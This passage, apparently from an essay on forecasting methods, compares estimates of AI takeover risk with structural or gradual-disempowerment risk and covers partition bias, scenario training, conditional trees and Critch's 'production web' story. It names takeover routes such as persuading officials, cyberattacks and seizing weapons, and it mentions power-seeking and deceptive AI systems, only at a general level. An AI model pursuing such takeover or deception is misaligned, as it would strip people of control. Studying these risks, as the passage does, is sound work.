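People who agree about how likely two risks are can still have good reasons to give them different amounts of attention, such as a difference in severity. An AI takeover that kills everyone is worse than a future in which people live comfortably without any say in how the world is run, though some would consider both existential catastrophes. Similarly, a murder victim typically loses more years of life than someone who dies of emphysema, and this difference, which death counts don't show, may explain some of the extra concern about murder.

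Another consideration is tractability, or how much good extra effort would do. Suppose takeover has a 4% chance and structural catastrophe 6%, and a funder has $10 million that could cut the first risk by a quarter or the second by a twentieth. That is a reduction of 1 percentage point for takeover but only 0.3 for structural catastrophe, so the funder should spend the money on reducing takeover risk, despite thinking takeover less likely. However, structural risk may look intractable partly because so few people have tried to reduce it, in which case spending a small amount to find out how tractable it is could be worth a lot.

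A risk also gets more attention when responsibility for it is clear. After an attack, officials know which company to question and what to ask it to change. They could respond to a report on youth employment through education, taxes or competition law, or do nothing, and each ministry can expect another to act first.

Institutional interest is harder to defend as a reason for focusing on one risk over another, but it doesn't require a mistake about probability either. Kulveit argues that careers, research funding and professional networks in AI safety have developed around other ways of thinking about the risk. He guesses that fewer than ten economists take gradual disempowerment seriously, and says that a problem spanning so many disciplines is hard to justify in a grant proposal. A researcher who accepted his argument might still choose a subject that is easier to fund. At an institute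 founded to study structural risk, the same incentives would favour that subject.

A funder could check whether bias plays any part by having its staff rate each proposed project and record their reasons. They would rate the chance of the catastrophe the project addresses, how bad it would be, and how much the money would reduce the risk. If projects on structural risk received less money than others with the same ratings, something besides these judgements would be affecting the funder's choices. If the ratings explained the spending, any bias would have to be in the ratings, and the funder would need to test whether they changed when the wording or the categories did.

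## Tested ways to correct the comparison

If people's estimates of takeover and structural risk change with the wording or the list of categories, someone has to decide which version to use. Researchers have tried several remedies for this kind of error, mostly on business problems and political forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried one related method on AI risk, but used it to find informative questions, not to correct a bias.

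### Thinking of more causes

People tend to forget causes that a list leaves out. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a 1988 experiment in which Dubé-Rioux and Russo found this among hospitality managers. When they removed six of the twelve causes listed in one branch of a fault tree, very little of the missing causes' probability moved to "all other".

Dubé-Rioux and Russo tried having managers think of further causes before judging "all other". This remedy can help only with causes people can think of, so it may do less for estimates of AI catastrophe than for estimates about hotels. As in the car study, a higher figure for "all other" would show that the answers were more consistent, but not that they were more accurate.

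There is some evidence that breaking a problem into parts improves accuracy. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, researchers randomly assigned 151 people to answer a problem either directly or in parts. The group that answered in parts was more accurate.

But imagining scenarios can also distort people's estimates. In the scenario exercises that Philip Tetlock described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts imagined more possible futures, and their probabilities could then add up to more than 100%. Suppose an expert gives a country a 50% chance of staying as it is, 30% of improving and 20% of getting worse. After imagining each future in detail, the expert says 60%, 50% and 40%, a total of 150%. Scaling these down to a total of 100% gives 40%, 33% and 27%. The probabilities are coherent again, but the chance of no change has fallen from 50% to 40% even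 though the expert has learned nothing about the country.

Tetlock later helped test a more disciplined version. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to different kinds of training and teamwork. In scenario training, some learned to imagine new futures and use decision trees, but also to avoid predicting too much change or giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Others learned about probability, including how to start from the frequency of similar past events. Each course took about 45 minutes.

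The researchers then compared the forecasts with what happened, using the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. These are the average scores in the first year for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Forecasters | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
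| Working alone, first week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Working alone, last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| In teams, first week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams, last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Overall, scenario training improved forecasts, and probability training improved them more. This is stronger evidence than the fault-tree experiments provide, because the forecasts were checked against what happened. However, the scenario course combined several lessons, so the benefit may not have come from imagining more futures. The questions also stayed open for only about three months on average, and most had only two possible answers. One of the probability course's main methods, counting past cases, could not be used for AI catastrophe because there are none.

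### Subtracting the even split

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, took a different approach, which was to correct people's answers afterwards. Their model works like the earlier example of the judge, whose answers mixed a real belief with an even split:

answer = w × 1/n + (1 − w) × belief

Here n is the number of categories and w is the weight on the even split. If two questions offer the same number of categories, the even split adds the same amount to both answers, so subtracting one answer from the other removes that amount.

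Suppose a judge with the same weight of 0.4 on the even split believes that 50% of AI catastrophes would involve takeover alone, 30% structural causes alone, and 20% both. An analyst asks the judge about each category against "everything else". Each question has two categories, so the even split is 50%, and each answer is 0.6 times the judge's belief plus 20 points. The three answers are 50%, 38% and 32%, which add up to 120%.

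The analyst then asks about pairs. For "structural causes alone, or both", the judge says 50%. Subtracting the 32% the judge gave for "both" leaves 18 points for structural causes alone. The same method gives 30 points for takeover alone and 12 for both. These add up to 60, and scaling them up to 100 recovers what the judge believes:

| Category | Belief | Answer | After subtraction | Scaled to 100% |
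|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover alone | 50% | 50% | 30 points | 50% |
| Structural causes alone | 30% | 38% | 18 points | 30% |
| Both | 20% | 32% | 12 points | 20% |

The correction works perfectly here because the invented judge follows the model exactly. Clemen and Ulu had experimental support for the model, but they called their evidence for the correction preliminary. Even a perfect correction would reveal only what someone believes, and that belief could still be wrong.

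Real people also remember their previous answers. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* adds this problem to the model and estimates the size of each bias in two data sets. A summary of what appears to be the same research, on the grants website Grantome, distinguishes two kinds of "carryover". People may stay close to a number they have already given, or they may calculate a new answer from earlier ones. For example, after giving 38% for structural causes alone, the judge might simply subtract that from 100% to get 62% for everything else. The research found partition dependence and carryover for most questions and people, so an analyst who ignores carryover may correct for partition dependence by the wrong amount.

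*Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) presents another model meant to separate what people report from what they believe. One reason to separate them is that partition dependence can be mistaken for other biases. If a survey lists four kinds of takeover and one kind of structural risk, high estimates for takeover may come from the list rather than from vivid stories.

### Questions that would change a forecaster's mind

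The Forecasting Research Institute has tried asking forecasters which future events would change their estimates of AI risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each for the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, then for earlier events that would change that probability a lot. A conditional tree shows these events as branches, with a new estimate at the end of each.

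The researchers turned the events into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters, mostly sceptical about AI risk, estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of extinction risk. These two estimates give the question's value of information. A question about an event that would cause great alarm but almost certainly won't happen has a low value, because a forecaster doesn't expect to learn much by waiting to see whether it happens.

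Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Two of the best interview questions resemble the two sides of this comparison. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have taken away basic freedoms on a large scale, for instance by preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. It scored 3.55% of the maximum possible value. The other is whether, by 2050, developers will have had to spend more than $5 million trying to disable or destroy an AI system that sought power. It scored 1.59%, while the best popular question scored 0.28%.

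So these forecasters did not respond only to an AI system with motives of its own. But the comparison is rough, because the two questions have different deadlines and a score depends partly on how likely the event is. There were also only eight forecasters, and some of their answers were quick guesses about remote possibilities.

Experts valued questions about advanced abilities and whether developers had aligned AI more than the superforecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar difference between concerned participants and sceptics in its adversarial collaboration. A questionnaire that tracks only one group's preferred warning signs could therefore give the other group no reason to change its mind.

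Conditional trees can't correct the comparison in their current form. The final question counted only futures in which the world's population falls below 5,000 and AI is a direct cause, so a future in which people survive without any control would not count. The trees also record how forecasters expect to change their minds, and those expectations could be biased. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as questions start to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would.

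### Giving structural risk its own stories

If takeover scenarios have an advantage because they make better stories, one remedy is to write stories about structural risk. Critch (2021) did this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, after an earlier post that contained no concrete extinction scenarios.

In his main story, companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions. The software soon does the managers' jobs, and companies that refuse to automate fall behind. Highly automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. It sells people cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that it is harming them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy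 resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water, and humanity dies out.

Critch then retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks automating to keep up, and the ending stays the same. He wants readers to notice that competition drives the process no matter who carries out each step, so correcting one company or system may not stop it.

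The details gave critics something specific to question. One critic asked why automated companies that served their shareholders would let the shareholders run out of food and water. Critch answered that company boards would tell their automated chief executives to stop checking decisions with the board, because the checks made the company too slow to compete. Readers can judge that prediction more easily than a general claim about incentives.

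However, Critch also writes that if readers find the stories "not-too-hard to envision", it is probably because they find the market forces behind them fairly realistic. The experiments on imagination suggest another explanation, that being able to picture something makes it seem more likely. Retelling the story also risks inflating the reader's estimate. If a reader gave the whole process 3% beforehand, the three versions have to share that 3%, but a reader who gives each version 3% and adds them up will get 9%.

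A simpler way to match the two sides is to describe both in the same format. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does this for six risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control. Each description names a hazard, an event and a consequence, and includes a flowchart and a historical precedent. A shared format prevents one side from having all the detail, but this one may still suit sudden risks better. It requires an event, which a gradual loss of control may not have, and a chain of steps poorly represents several institutions making one another worse. The models also aren't meant to be quantitative, so they help people see what could go wrong but don't estimate how likely it is.

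Describing both risks in equal detail should reduce any advantage that one gets from vividness, but it can raise both estimates. Suppose a reader who has seen only a takeover story gives takeover 8% and structural catastrophe 4%, counting no outcome under both. An equally detailed structural story then raises the second figure to 8%, which closes the gap but increases the total from 12% to 16%. Part of that increase may be justified if the story describes a route to catastrophe the reader had never considered. If it doesn't, the reader now has two inflated estimates instead of one. The original gap may also have been right, since equally vivid risks need not be equally likely.

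Support theory suggests including some stories in which things go well. In one, regulators might notice that banks no longer review loans, then make them start again. In another, engineers might catch a deceptive system before it gains access to anything important. Without such stories, readers get detailed reasons to expect a catastrophe but only a general idea of how people might avoid one.

### One comparison, step by step

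These remedies can be combined, although nobody appears to have tried all of them together on estimates of AI risk. For example, a forecaster might initially estimate an 8% chance of an AI takeover by 2100 and a 2% chance that structural causes will lead to human extinction by 2050. She can't conclude from these figures that takeover is four times as likely, because they have different deadlines and outcomes.

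She therefore chooses one end state and one date for both. The end state is that, by the end of 2060, humans are either extinct or unable to overrule the AI systems that run their economies and governments, with no realistic way to regain that power. Out of 1,000 possible futures, she now expects 60 to reach this state through takeover and 50 through structural causes. The takeover figure is lower than before because she expected some takeovers after 2060. The structural figure is higher because it covers ten more years and includes futures in which people survive without control. Her beliefs haven't changed, but takeover now looks only slightly more likely than structural causes. This step needs no experimental support, because comparing different outcomes is a mistake in logic.

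Next she needs a rule for overlapping cases. She counts a catastrophe as structural if it probably would not have happened without competition, and puts it under both headings if it was also a takeover. She thinks 20 of the 1,000 futures belong under both, so the total is 60 + 50 − 20, or 90. Takeover's conditional share is 60/90, or 67%, and structural risk's is 50/90, or 56%. This rule also rests on reasoning, and a different definition of "structural" would give a different share.

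She makes these estimates before seeing any list of routes, so that a list cannot influence them. She then divides each side into three named routes and an "any other" heading, and puts every future under the route that contributes most to it. For takeover, she gives 30 futures to persuading officials, 25 to cyberattacks, 20 to seizing weapons and 15 to any other route. For structural risk, she gives 30 to automated companies, 20 to governments that no longer need taxpayers, 20 to automated armed forces and 10 to any other route. She now thinks 25 futures involve both takeover and structural causes.

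The parts add up to 90 for takeover and 80 for structural risk, each 30 more than her original estimate. The fault-tree experiments and support theory give good reason to expect this kind of increase. She can't use them to work out how much of it comes from remembering neglected routes and how much from inflation, so she keeps both sets of figures.

Finally, she repeats the exercise with someone else's list. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends something similar: putting your own probabilities into another person's breakdown of a problem. The new list divides both sides by where people first lose control, whether in companies, governments, the armed forces or elsewhere. Her estimates now add up to 75 futures for takeover and 85 for structural risk, with 30 in both.

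| Version | Takeover | Structural | Both | Total | Takeover share | Structural share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholes only | 60 | 50 | 20 | 90 | 67% | 56% |
| Her own list | 90 | 80 | 25 | 145 | 62% | 55% |
| Another person's list | 75 | 85 | 30 | 130 | 58% | 65% |

Experiments on partition dependence support using a second list to check how much her answers depend on the first. They don't show that averaging the versions would be more accurate than using any one of them. She may also remember her earlier total and adjust the parts to match it, which could make the versions agree too closely. Leaving a few weeks between versions might help.

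She should report a 9% to 14.5% chance of reaching the end state, with a takeover share of 58% to 67% and a structural share of 55% to 65%. These ranges cover only the effect of changing the list, so her real uncertainty about AI is much larger. She still has reason to drop the claim that takeover is four times as likely, but she can't firmly rank the two risks, because structural risk has a larger share than takeover on one list and a smaller share on the other.
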